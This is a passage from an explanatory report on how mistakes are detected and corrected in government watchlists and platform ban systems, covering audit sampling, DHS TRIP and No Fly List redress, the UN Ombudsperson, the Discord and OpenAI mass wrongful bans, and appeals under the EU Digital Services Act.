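Letting entries lapse and relisting them if needed is much riskier when only another crime can reveal a mistake. A shop that lets a real thief's entry lapse finds out only if someone sees him steal again. Few people would accept waiting for another attack to find such a mistake in a terrorist watchlist. It is less risky to have a maintainer decide, before each entry lapses, whether the evidence still justifies it.

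On a list of 1.1 million people, reviewing everyone annually would require about 3,000 decisions a day, two and a half times the number of records the Threat Screening Center now handles daily. Reviewing everyone every five years would require about 600 a day. Maintainers with that workload might renew almost everything, so the review would only look like a safeguard. It would make more sense to review weakly supported entries more often than well-supported ones.

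A deletion date also achieves nothing if nobody deletes the data. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports that inspectors found custody photographs that police should already have deleted. According to LBC, some were still available for facial recognition searches. Biometric Update reports that Metropolitan Police staff review data before deleting it by hand, and that the regulator warned the force could keep data improperly if somebody missed a review. Software could instead delete each photograph on its due date unless a named person had recorded a reason to keep it. A missed review would then lead to deletion, sometimes of a photograph the police were entitled to keep.

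### How many entries should an auditor check?

Few organisations can re-examine every entry as NCMEC did, and thoroughly investigating even one may take hours. Maintainers and auditors usually check a random sample instead, in which every entry has the same chance of selection.

If an auditor investigates 300 random entries and finds no errors, the list may still contain bad entries that the sample missed by chance. If a proportion p of the list is wrong, the chance that all 300 entries are right is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1 per cent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher error rate would produce a clean sample even less often, so statisticians call 1 per cent the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of entries checked gives roughly the same bound.

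An error rate of 1 per cent on a list of 1.1 million people would mean 11,000 wrongly listed. The clean sample can't rule out that many mistakes, though there may be fewer, or none. To bring the upper bound down to 110 people, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 random entries and find no errors.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong entry in the sample. If the auditor reads only the files, and half of the wrong entries have convincing files, the upper bound doubles to about 2 per cent, or 22,000 people. A small sample investigated carefully can therefore be more useful than a large one checked quickly. For a shop's list, careful investigation would mean obtaining till records and camera footage before the shop deletes them.

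The reliability of an audit depends much more on the number of entries checked than on the percentage of the list. Under the police rule of examining 1 per cent of records, a force with 100,000 records would check 1,000. If all of those were in order, the upper bound on the share of its records with problems would be about 0.3 per cent. A force with 2,000 records would check only 20, and even if it found no problems, up to 14 per cent of its records could have them. For small forces, a minimum sample size would be a better rule than a fixed percentage.

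Sampling estimates how many entries are bad but finds only those in the sample. If Concentrix had checked 300 random files from NCMEC's list instead of all of them, it would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding none of the 59 exceptions. It could then have correctly concluded that fewer than 1 per cent of files were wrong, but all 59 would have stayed on the list. If the first sample contains a worrying number of errors, the operator has a reason to pay for a fuller check.

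Auditors can also find more mistakes for the same effort by sampling risky entries more heavily, such as those with a single witness or an uncertain age. But they have to correct for this oversampling when they estimate the error rate of the whole list. If a tenth of entries are risky, and 20 per cent of those are wrong compared with 1 per cent of the rest, the overall error rate is 2.9 per cent. A sample drawn equally from the two groups would have an error rate of 10.5 per cent.

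### Why complaints are not enough

The people on a list know better than anyone whether they did what their entries allege, but many don't know they are listed, so counting complaints can miss many errors. Imagine two lists, each with 1,000 wrong entries. The operator of the first notifies people when adding them, and 300 of those wrongly listed complain. The second list is secret, and only 5 find out and complain. Someone who judged the lists by their complaints would think the second was much more accurate.

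A lack of appeals doesn't show that entries are correct either. When Michigan reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed most of them, tens of thousands in all.

The share of complaints that succeed is also a poor measure of how many entries on the whole list are wrong. It could be high because innocent people are more likely to complain, or low because guilty people have nothing to lose by trying. It also depends on how willing reviewers are to admit a mistake. Government redress figures have the same limitation, since they cover only travellers who applied.

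Complaints are more useful as leads to other bad entries. When Facewatch accepted that Danielle Horan had stolen nothing, it suspended the branches involved from using its system. An operator could also re-examine every other entry from those branches, because whatever led staff to report one innocent customer may have led them to report others. It would need to count these results separately from the random sample, since a few careless branches could make the whole list look worse than it is.

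## How does someone get off a government security list?

In the United States, travellers who think they are on the terrorist watchlist, or that officials keep mistaking them for someone who is, can apply to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the program for the Department of Homeland Security, which by law must offer a "timely and fair process" to people it has wrongly treated as a threat to aviation.

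The traveller fills in an online form, describes what happened and sends a copy of a passport or other identity document. In a filing from late 2025, DHS estimates that the form takes half an hour. It expects about 26,000 requests a year and has ten full-time employees to handle them. That works out to about 48 minutes of staff time per request, although other agencies do much of the work on watchlist cases.

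Few requests involve the watchlist. GAO counted roughly 20,000 requests from US persons (citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents) between December 2021 and September 2023, and 289 came from people who were on the list or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. Most of the rest had other causes, such as random selection. A 2023 report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee found at least 22 reasons why Americans might face extra screening or be unable to travel.

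DHS TRIP sends watchlist cases to the redress office of the Threat Screening Center, which maintains the list. The redress office asks the agencies that nominated the person for current information, and the Center then keeps, amends or removes the entry. The appeal reviewer therefore works for the organisation that accepted the nomination and relies heavily on the agencies that made it, and usually nobody outside the government reads the file.

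At the end of the process, DHS TRIP sends the traveller a letter, which may confirm that officials have made any necessary changes to the traveller's records but normally leaves out whether the traveller was on the watchlist. The Senate committee's staff complained that applicants can't tell what will happen on their next trip or whether redress worked. A flight without extra screening doesn't prove that it worked, since a person previously screened for some other reason may not be selected that day.

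Other ways to get off a list seldom help. According to GAO, agencies usually refuse to confirm watchlist status in response to freedom of information requests, and ombudsmen at the border and airport agencies refer people back to DHS TRIP. Inspectors general can investigate a complaint but may have no power to clear the person who made it.

### The No Fly List

People on the No Fly List used to get the same uninformative letter. Thirteen Americans challenged this in *Latif v. Holder*, and in 2014 a federal court in Oregon ruled that the procedure violated due process because the government had not told them whether they were on the list or why, which left them no meaningful way to respond. The court ordered the government to create a better procedure but did not order it to remove anyone from the list. The government then told seven of the thirteen that they were not on it.

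Under the procedure revised in 2015, a US person who has been unable to board a flight can go through two more stages after the ordinary review. If the Center decides that the person belongs on the No Fly List, DHS TRIP confirms the listing and offers more information. At the second stage, it identifies the criterion the person met and, where security allows, provides an unclassified summary of the evidence. The person can reply and send supporting documents.

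At the third stage, the Center's redress office sends a recommendation to the head of TSA, who reads the whole redress file. The TSA head can keep the person on the No Fly List, remove or downgrade them, or send the case back to the Center. Before 2015, the Center had the final say. The change added a decision-maker from another agency, but the evidence still comes from the same sources. Several courts, including a federal appeals court in 2019, have since held that the revised procedure is constitutional.

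The case of Saadiq Long shows how much a person may learn this way. *Saadiq Long v. Pamela Jo Bondi*, with opinions by the federal appeals judges Rushing and Gregory (2025), recounts his history. Long, an American who had served in the Air Force for nearly eleven years, was living in Qatar in 2012 when an airline refused to fly him to the United States to visit his sick mother. He sued in 2015 and applied for redress again. Officials then told him he was on the No Fly List because he had "participated in training" that might make him a threat, and because he had been arrested in November 2015 in Gaziantep, a Turkish city near the Syrian border.

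Long could try to explain the arrest, but it would be very hard to disprove an allegation of training without knowing what the training was or when and where it happened. The passages the court quotes include none of those details. The arrest came three years after the airline turned him away, so it might explain why he was still on the list in 2019, but not why he was on it in 2012. He sent a written response, and TSA decided to keep him on the list.

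Very few people use the later stages. GAO found that nine US persons asked for more information between December 2021 and September 2023. The government downgraded one of them, and the other eight cases were still open at the end of the period. One person asked for a decision from the head of TSA and stayed on the list. There are too few cases to tell whether the extra stages correct mistakes, but they show that the process can be slow.

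### Clearing people who were never on the list

Border officials correct a wrong match by creating an override record, which states that the traveller is not the person on the list. They do this when the Center tells them about the mistake, so the traveller doesn't have to ask for the record or carry anything.

TSA's Cleared List requires more from the traveller. After DHS TRIP tells TSA about the mistake, TSA adds the traveller to the list, and the traveller receives a seven-digit redress control number to enter when buying a ticket. The screening software uses the number to determine which of two people with similar details is flying. GAO says that travellers who use it correctly should avoid delays from mistaken identity. Someone who forgets to enter it may be stopped again.

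Neither fix clears a person everywhere. The override record is in the border agency's system and the Cleared List is in TSA's, but police officers see watchlist information through an FBI database, so a redress number in an airline booking does not help at a traffic stop. The number also does not exempt anyone from random searches or remove a person who really is on the watchlist.

### What happened to 289 inquiries

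GAO's figures give the best public picture of what redress achieves for US persons:

| Outcome | Inquiries | Share of inquiries from people on the list |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 64% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 33% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of it | 9 | 3% |
| Misidentified and never on the list | 21 | – |

Leaving out the 21 misidentifications, 268 inquiries came from people on the watchlist. The government removed or downgraded the listing in 97 of these cases, about 36 per cent. This suggests that applying is worthwhile for someone on the list. It also means that the Center's routine reviews had left in place many entries that it was willing to change once somebody asked.

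But the 36 per cent covers only people who applied, so it is not the watchlist's error rate. US persons are also an unusual part of the list, and the Senate committee's staff put them at less than 0.5 per cent of it in 2019, so we can learn almost nothing from these figures about the foreigners who make up the rest.

Suppose 5,000 US persons are on the watchlist, a little under 0.5 per cent of 1.1 million people. The 97 changes would then affect about 2 per cent of those 5,000. If everyone who didn't apply for redress belonged on the list, only that 2 per cent of entries would have needed changing. If the others were just like the applicants, 36 per cent would have needed changing, or about 1,800 people. The redress figures are consistent with either possibility.

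A changed entry may have been correct when it was made. Officials at the Center told GAO that they may remove someone who was correctly listed on the information available at the time. GAO's count doesn't separate these outdated entries from those of people who should never have been listed. Some of the 171 unchanged entries may also have been mistakes that the reviewers missed, particularly where the applicant did not know what to deny.

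### Should the government tell people that they are listed?

In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, published a report on the watchlist. In Recommendation 7, the board favoured telling more people that they are on the list. Beth Williams, its Republican member, dissented from that recommendation, and her colleagues Sharon Bradford Franklin and Edward Felten wrote a reply defending it.

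The government argues that listings should stay secret because a suspect who learns of one may destroy evidence, change behaviour or work out how investigators found him. People could also use redress to test the list. If DHS TRIP told all applicants whether they were listed, a terrorist group could have ten members apply and then send the ones who weren't.

This is also why officials don't tell people that they are not on the list. If they did, anyone who wasn't told could infer that he was on it. Secrecy therefore burdens thousands of applicants who have no connection with the watchlist, as well as the few hundred who do.

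The main argument for disclosure is that people can't correct an accusation they have never heard, as Rahinah Ibrahim's case showed. Officials may also take more care over a nomination if they know they might have to justify it to the person concerned.

Supporters of disclosure can point out that the government already tells US persons when they are on the No Fly List, which is supposed to contain some of the most dangerous people on the watchlist. If that is safe enough, it is hard to see why telling someone on a less restrictive part of the list would always be too dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because someone who has been refused a flight already has a strong clue, so a letter would tell them much less than it would tell someone who had noticed nothing unusual.

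The government can sometimes disclose the allegation without confirming the listing. According to GAO, when transport workers appeal the refusal of a security credential, TSA may send them a summary of the damaging information behind the refusal but will not confirm whether they are on the watchlist. The worker can then answer the allegation, which is usually more useful than knowing the name of the list. DHS TRIP could do something similar for people who are repeatedly searched because of the watchlist, at least where the information isn't classified. An intelligent suspect might still guess that he was listed, so this would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

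A security-cleared lawyer could see more of the classified information in a case. During argument in *FBI v. Fikre*, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked why the government couldn't show the judge, and perhaps cleared counsel, enough classified information to decide whether the case should continue. The government's lawyer answered that this happens when such cases reach the merits, according to *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* (2024), a letter the Justice Department sent to clarify the exchange. Many cases never get that far because the government takes the person off the list first.

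### Removal without an assurance

The Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) summarises Yonas Fikre's allegations, which no court had yet tested. Fikre, an American who had come from Sudan and lived in Oregon, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. He says FBI agents there told him he was on the No Fly List, questioned him about his mosque and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He says he refused, and that authorities in the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request.

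Fikre sued while stranded in Sweden. In 2016 the government took him off the list and asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. It later added a declaration that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information". Its lawyer told the Supreme Court that Fikre had been off the list for eight years and could not reasonably expect to be put back on it for the same reasons.

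The Court unanimously disagreed. The declaration covered what Fikre had already done, but not what would happen if he did something similar again. If attending a particular mosque had contributed to his listing, for example, he couldn't know whether going back would put him on the list again. The government had to show that it would not resume the conduct he was challenging, and it had not done so.

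This ruling allowed Fikre's lawsuit to continue, and it means the government can no longer count on ending a case simply by taking the plaintiff off the list. The ACLU (2023), an American civil liberties group, had argued in a brief supporting Fikre that the government was using removal to end lawsuits. The ruling did not find his listing unlawful, and it does not require the government to promise anything to people it removes through DHS TRIP.

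A less cynical explanation for some of these removals is that the lawsuit prompts a new review, which finds that the evidence no longer meets the standard. GAO reports that when a person with a watchlist-related redress inquiry sues, the Center's redress office asks the relevant agencies for updated information within ten days. If this explanation is right, these people should have received a prompt check without having to sue.

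Long benefited from the *Fikre* ruling. The Center had removed him from the No Fly List while his own case was pending, with a similarly limited promise, and an appeals court had ruled his claims moot. The same court revived them in August 2025. Judge Rushing's majority opinion also allowed him to pursue his claims about the wider watchlist, which still included him. Removal from the No Fly List had allowed Long to fly, but other consequences of the watchlist continued. TSA had preliminarily refused him two credentials he wanted for his work as a truck driver, and he says Oklahoma City police stopped him five times in about three months because of his watchlist status.

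A government promise not to relist someone can still end that person's lawsuit. Judge Wilkins (2025) describes how Fahmi Moharam, a citizen of the United States and Yemen, was unable to board a flight home in 2017 and learned through redress that he was on the No Fly List. The government later removed him. Bloomberg Law's *No Fly List Removal of Yemeni American Moots D.C. Circuit Appeal* (2025) reports that his appeal was then dismissed as moot because the government gave assurances that he was off the list and would not return to it. Courts evidently have to examine each assurance, so a person leaving the list can't assume that *Fikre* guarantees a ruling on whether the listing was justified.

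Even choosing a court is complicated. Only a federal appeals court can overturn TSA's final order keeping someone on the No Fly List, but claims about the wider watchlist have gone to district courts. In the case of a man named Khalid, who was challenging both, the D.C. Circuit (2026) pointed out that if a district court took him off the watchlist, he would automatically come off the No Fly List too. The district court would in effect have overturned an order it had no power to review. The Center, by contrast, can remove a person from either list at any time, according to an appeals court opinion published by FindLaw.

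### What has changed since 2025

GAO's March 2025 recommendations included deadlines for redress, closer monitoring of the Center's reviews of US persons, and a yearly review by the National Counterterrorism Center of the US persons it nominates. Seven agencies agreed with the recommendations addressed to them. By August, GAO had closed only the recommendation on redress requests about people nominated by DHS. The department's intelligence office now expects staff to answer these requests within 30 or 45 days, depending on priority, and says responses have taken 11 days on average.

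In August 2025 there was still no overall time limit for a watchlist inquiry, so a fast answer from one office could sit unread in another. According to a later DHS filing, TSA has added questions and space for suggestions to its customer surveys, and will send one of the surveys 90 days after closing a case. The surveys may show whether applicants understood the letter they received, but applicants can't report whether officials corrected an entry, because officials won't confirm that the entry exists.

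PolicyRisk's *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* summarises a bill in Congress that would make DHS check its nominations before submitting them and audit a random selection every month. If an audit found a mistake, DHS would have to notify the Threat Screening Center and the National Counterterrorism Center within 24 hours. If the mistake remained uncorrected after 30 days, DHS would have to consult the director of the FBI or of the National Counterterrorism Center. The bill had been introduced but had no cosponsors when PolicyRisk summarised it. It would help catch mistakes in DHS's nominations, but not in those from the FBI or intelligence agencies. The summary mentions no new right for people to be told that they are listed.

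The watchdog that recommended more disclosure has lost most of its members. Just Security reports that President Trump dismissed all the Democratic members a week into his new administration. The board needs at least three members to finalise policy recommendations or start new inquiries, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. By April 2026 Williams was its only member, and she issued a report supporting a surveillance law, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Since she had dissented from Recommendation 7, the board is unlikely to press for it soon.

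### An independent reviewer at the United Nations

The United Nations uses a more independent procedure for one of its lists, the ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida sanctions list. Governments must freeze the assets of people and organisations on this list, and stop those people from travelling. A committee of the 15 Security Council members maintains the list. Anyone on it can ask an Ombudsperson, who doesn't represent any government, to examine their case.

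The Ombudsperson's office exists in large part because of the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN listed him in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets as a result. He had no hearing, and the EU had not shown him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, holding that EU measures had to respect fundamental rights even when they carried out a Security Council decision. European governments now risked having to choose between obeying their own courts and obeying the UN. The Security Council created the office in December 2009.

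An Ombudsperson first spends about four months gathering information from governments and UN experts. Over roughly the next two months, the Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, listens to the answers and usually arranges a meeting. DHS TRIP applicants, by contrast, correspond with officials on paper. A reviewer who meets the petitioner can follow up on vague answers and explore whether someone who once supported Al-Qaida has really broken with it.

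The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report and a recommendation. The test is whether there is now enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. The petitioner doesn't have to prove that the original decision was mistaken, so the test covers outdated entries as well as wrong ones.

At first the Ombudsperson could only offer observations, and any committee member could block a removal. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep the person listed or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. A single government can therefore no longer prevent removal just by withholding its consent. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the person listed, the person stays on the list.

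Kadi got off the UN list through this procedure in 2012. The following year, the Court of Justice upheld a second ruling in his favour because the EU had not substantiated the allegations against him. By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson had completed roughly 90 cases, most of which ended in removal, but as with DHS TRIP, the share removed is not the error rate of the whole list.

Governments can refuse to share secret evidence with the Ombudsperson, and petitioners may never see what the Ombudsperson has seen. The office cannot order compensation or make a bank reopen an account. People on the UN's other sanctions lists can't use it. Ombudspersons have worked on consultants' contracts without the job security of a judge, and one, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, left in 2021 after criticising the office's lack of institutional independence.

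It would also be hard to copy the procedure for every list. Petitioners already know they are on the UN sanctions list because the UN publishes it to tell banks whose money to freeze. The list contains a few hundred names, so one person can study each petition for months. DHS TRIP receives 26,000 requests a year and handles a secret list of more than a million people. But by GAO's figures, it received only about three watchlist-related inquiries a week from US persons. A small independent office with access to classified files could interview all of those applicants, even if the government still withheld some of the evidence from them.

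## What happens when a platform bans an account by mistake?

People on a government watchlist need a reviewer to decide in their favour. In 2026 reviewers at Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, had already decided in favour of thousands of users, who stayed banned anyway. Discord's software had matched their pictures to known harmful material, though they had posted only harmless images, such as chessboards and screenshots from the game Minecraft. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the company's figures of about 8,200 accounts from May to early July and 200 more over the following weekend. (Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, gave a total of about 8,200.)

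### Three failures at Discord

Discord intended a match only to stop the user from uploading anything while a staff member checked the image. If the image was harmless, the user would then be able to carry on as before.

| Step | What Discord intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Software finds images similar to known harmful material | It also picked out harmless images |
| Action | Uploads pause during the check | A bug banned the account |
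| Review | A member of staff checks the image | Staff cleared the account |
| Clearing | The restriction ends | The same bug kept the ban in place |

The bans came from false matches, so deleting an entry from the list would have been the wrong remedy. Discord did not name its method, but PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes a likely one, perceptual hashing. The software turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours. The resulting hash leaves out most of the detail, so two unrelated grids could plausibly have similar hashes. That might explain the chessboard bans, but Vishnevskiy said only about 200 of the bans involved grids and the other 8,000 or so involved other benign images.

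Discord had people check the results of similarity matching because it knew the matching makes mistakes. If everything else had worked, a wrong match would have briefly stopped the user from uploading, but the action failure made the mistake much more serious. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports one user's claim that Discord permanently suspended their account for alleged child abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot.

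The clearing failure probably did the most harm, because it turned a ban that should have ended with the review into one that could last for two months. Stricter matching would have meant fewer wrongful bans, but the remaining ones would still have outlasted the review. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* calls it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban, and if Discord's account is right, no reviewer made that decision.

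The bug went unnoticed for a long time. If it began on 1 May, Discord wrongly banned about 130 accounts a day, and more if it began later that month. The 200 bans over the weekend of 4 and 5 July come to about 100 a day, so that weekend was no worse than usual. Users probably spotted the problem because the grids formed an odd pattern. About 130 bans a day are easy to miss in the totals of a service with more than 200 million monthly users. Discord could have found the mistaken bans by checking whether any accounts its reviewers had cleared were still banned.

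Discord says it has restored every affected account. Windows Central reports that X users dispute this in a community note, a correction that readers can add to a post.

### OpenAI's mass suspension

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a similar problem that summer. It confirmed on its status page that a fault "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", but didn't explain the fault or give the number of accounts. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of the updates, dates the incident to 5 June, although an OpenAI support worker later gave the date as 5 July. OpenAI started investigating at 13:26 UTC and marked the incident resolved less than three hours later. It was still finding more affected users that evening, and closed the incident the next morning, after nearly 17 hours.

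OpenAI traced the suspensions to a common cause and reversed them together, so users did not each have to prove their innocence. This is far quicker than handling thousands of separate appeals, and it helps people who would never have appealed. But Madbaron says in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that people who appealed immediately and lost stayed banned, while those who waited got their accounts back.

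OpenAI's support staff told Madbaron that they could not override a final appeal decision. They later said that OpenAI had banned the account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually. The fault may therefore not have caused Madbaron's ban. The claim about other users who appealed early is unconfirmed.

The finality rule could still keep a wrongly banned user locked out. A reviewer who doesn't yet know about a software fault may uphold a ban that it caused. If nobody can reopen that decision, the user is worse off for having appealed promptly. OpenAI did offer a way around this. When another user asked about rejected appeals in rvarella's *Account Deactivated*, support invited anyone whose account was deactivated during the incident and not yet restored to open a ticket.

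### Europe's appeal rules

Discord and OpenAI found and fixed these faults themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also gives users ways to challenge a ban that the platform thinks was right. First, Article 17 requires the platform to give its reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automation, and to tell the user how to contest the decision.

Article 20 then lets the user complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint promptly and can't rely on automation alone to decide it. If it rejects the complaint, the user can go to court or, under Article 21, take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) explains that these bodies must be free or charge only a nominal fee. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.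 A body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in exceptional cases.

Outsiders find it hard to check whether a person has really considered a complaint. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, tested the complaints system and reported the results in *Rights without reach* (2025). In 2024, TikTok processed 76 per cent of HateAid's complaints in exactly 30 minutes, which HateAid treats as a strong sign of automation. A system that releases replies at half-hour intervals could produce the same pattern, even if people made the decisions. X processed 88 per cent of complaints in under an hour, although it says that humans oversee all of them.

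In January 2026 a member of the European Parliament asked the European Commission how it enforces the ban on purely automated complaint decisions (Arimont, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). Breaches can lead to fines of up to 6 per cent of global revenue, according to *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a summary of the Commission's preliminary findings by the law firm RPC.

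According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions about content or accounts, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. Some of these reversals would presumably have happened without the Digital Services Act, because large platforms already had appeal systems.

Very few disputes go beyond a platform's internal complaint process. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's analysis of the largest platforms' own reports, users sent 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Many users have never heard of these bodies. Appeals Centre Europe, the Dublin body that Hughes runs, complains that platforms do too little to tell people about them.

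### When the reviewer has no evidence

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* records more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible for review. After reviewing the content, the Centre overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193. In another 7,378 cases, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the evidence within 30 days.

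Two disputes with TikTok show how much a decision can depend on seeing the evidence. A user in the Netherlands contested a ban for violence, but the post turned out to praise throwing a brick into somebody's apartment, so the Centre upheld the ban. A user in Romania contested a ban for hate speech. That post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, so the Centre recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike, a recorded violation that can count towards a ban. TikTok did both.

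If TikTok had sent neither post, both users could have won by default. The rulings would not have shown which of them had broken the rules or given TikTok any reason to think its ban was wrong. A default decision penalises a platform for withholding evidence, but it can't establish that a label is false. Because the decision isn't binding, the platform doesn't have to restore the account.

The evidence is missing far more often in disputes about bans than in other disputes:

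| What the user disputes | Share of decisions made by default | Share overturned when the Centre saw the content |
|---|---|---|
| A post that the platform left up | About a third | 63% |
| A post that the platform removed | About two thirds | 52% |
| An account ban | About 97% | 35% |

The 97 per cent figure follows from the Centre's other totals. When a platform leaves a post up, the Centre can use the link the user provides. After a removal or a ban, often only the platform has the material. The user may have kept copies of some posts but may not know which one led to the ban, particularly if the platform gave a vague reason.

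When reviewing a ban, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms often reply that they can't find it, or send the biography from the user's profile instead. Some claim that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeated violations, which the Centre says is incorrect.

A reviewer would sometimes need more than the last post to judge a ban. Most of the eligible bans were for supposedly breaking platforms' account policies. If a platform bans someone for returning after an earlier ban, for example, its evidence may be a matching device identifier or a pattern of logins. The reviewer would need those records and might need a technical explanation of them.

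By the end of March 2026, the Centre had been able to review fewer than 150 bans out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. It overturned 35 per cent of those it reviewed, but that rate is a very poor guide to the rest. For example, if 150 of 5,000 disputed bans were reviewed and about 52 overturned, the share of the 5,000 that were mistaken could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if every unreviewed ban was justified, to 98 per cent, if none was.

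The reviewed bans are not a random sample, because the platforms determined which evidence the Centre received. They may have sent the cases that were easiest to find, or those they expected to win. The Centre overturned 45 per cent of the Facebook bans it could review, 30 per cent of Instagram's and 25 per cent of TikTok's, but the Instagram figure is based on only 20 cases.

The Centre doesn't take disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts. This excludes some of the people given the most damaging labels, as well as people like Athenia Rodney, whose accounts Meta deleted after hackers seized them.

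### The platforms' replies

YouTube gave a legal reason for withholding content. Its spokesperson told Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards and that YouTube would not share users' data without a suitable agreement (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*). The concern was reasonable, since the material may include private information about other people. The two sides later signed an agreement and YouTube began sending content. It still maintains that comments fall outside the DSA, which the Centre disputes.

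Other platforms have blamed "operational limitations", Hughes says in Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*. Evidence from other dispute bodies gives this some independent support. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that a complicated process for connecting to platforms hindered cooperation in about 44 per cent of one Austrian body's admissible cases. A Hungarian body had technical trouble throughout 2025 with the system it used to send cases to one platform.

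Platform staff need the post behind a ban to decide the user's internal complaint properly. If the platform later can't find that post, the problem is more serious than slow paperwork, because either staff decided the complaint without it or the platform has since lost or deleted it. Data protection rules can justify deleting material, but a platform could keep the evidence for a ban until the time for challenging the ban has passed.

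A platform might also suspect the dispute bodies of bias. Platforms cover the costs and users choose the body, so a body could attract more business by siding with users. The Centre upheld about two thirds of the bans it could review, which gives little sign of such bias.

Platforms differ greatly in how often they follow rulings. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for the Berlin dispute body User Rights, report that in 2025 platforms ended up handling the disputed content as User Rights thought they should in 64.9 per cent of cases. The rate was nearly 90 per cent at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta's platforms.

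These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. A more useful figure for users is how often the person who complained got what they wanted, which was 69 per cent at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and below 7 per cent at Meta's platforms. These results may not apply to bans, since the cases also include removed posts and posts that users wanted taken down.

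Withholding evidence can make a ruling easier to ignore. In cases about restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to send the material, it had to decide 66 per cent on the basis that information was missing, nearly always for the user. A platform can dismiss such a ruling as uninformed, even though the platform itself failed to provide the information. This gives platforms less reason to cooperate, though it doesn't prove that any of them withholds evidence on purpose.

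Some platforms reverse their decisions before a ruling. User Rights sends the platform the user's explanation at the start of a case, and 35.8 per cent of its completed cases ended because the platform then changed its decision. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. An early correction is often the best outcome for the user, who gets the account or post back without waiting for a ruling.

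### What reversal rates measure

As with watchlist redress, a platform's reversal rate covers only the decisions that users challenge, but people often mistake it for the error rate. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta and succeeded in 35 per cent of cases. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* wrongly takes this to mean that more than a third of the platforms' moderation decisions were unjustified.

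Suppose a platform bans 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 40 per cent of the innocent users complain but only 5 per cent of the rightly banned users do, the platform receives 2,000 justified complaints and 4,750 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 2,000 of the 6,750 bans, or about 30 per cent. That matches the Commission's figure, although only 5 per cent of all the bans were wrong.

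Now suppose the platform makes complaining easier, so that 20 per cent of the rule-breakers complain, while innocent users complain as often as before. There are now 19,000 unjustified complaints, and the reversal rate falls to 9.5 per cent, even though the platform has made and corrected the same number of mistakes.

In Maynard's figures, YouTube reversed its decision after 9.6 per cent of complaints, TikTok after 46.2 per cent and the online shop SHEIN after 93.5 per cent. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, receives more hopeless complaints or is more reluctant to admit it was wrong. It also took action about 1.5 million times against people for filing manifestly unfounded complaints, far more than any other platform. This fits the idea that it receives many hopeless complaints, but a platform that rejected good complaints too readily might report the same thing.

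Outside bodies see a different selection of cases. If a platform corrects its obvious mistakes after internal complaints, mostly difficult cases remain, and the outside reversal rate may be low. If the platform rejects every complaint, the outside body receives the obvious mistakes too. Default decisions raise the reversal rate further because they count as wins for the user, whatever the evidence would have shown.

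| Share decided against the platform | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Internal complaints in the DSA's first two years | European Commission |
| 39% | Internal complaints to the largest platforms, late 2025, where they disclosed the result | Maynard |
| 35% | Bans reviewed with the evidence | Appeals Centre Europe |
| 59% | All disputes reviewed with the evidence | Appeals Centre Europe |
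| 88% | The same body's decisions, with defaults counted as wins | Appeals Centre Europe |
| 84% | All concluded User Rights cases in 2025 | Eder and colleagues |

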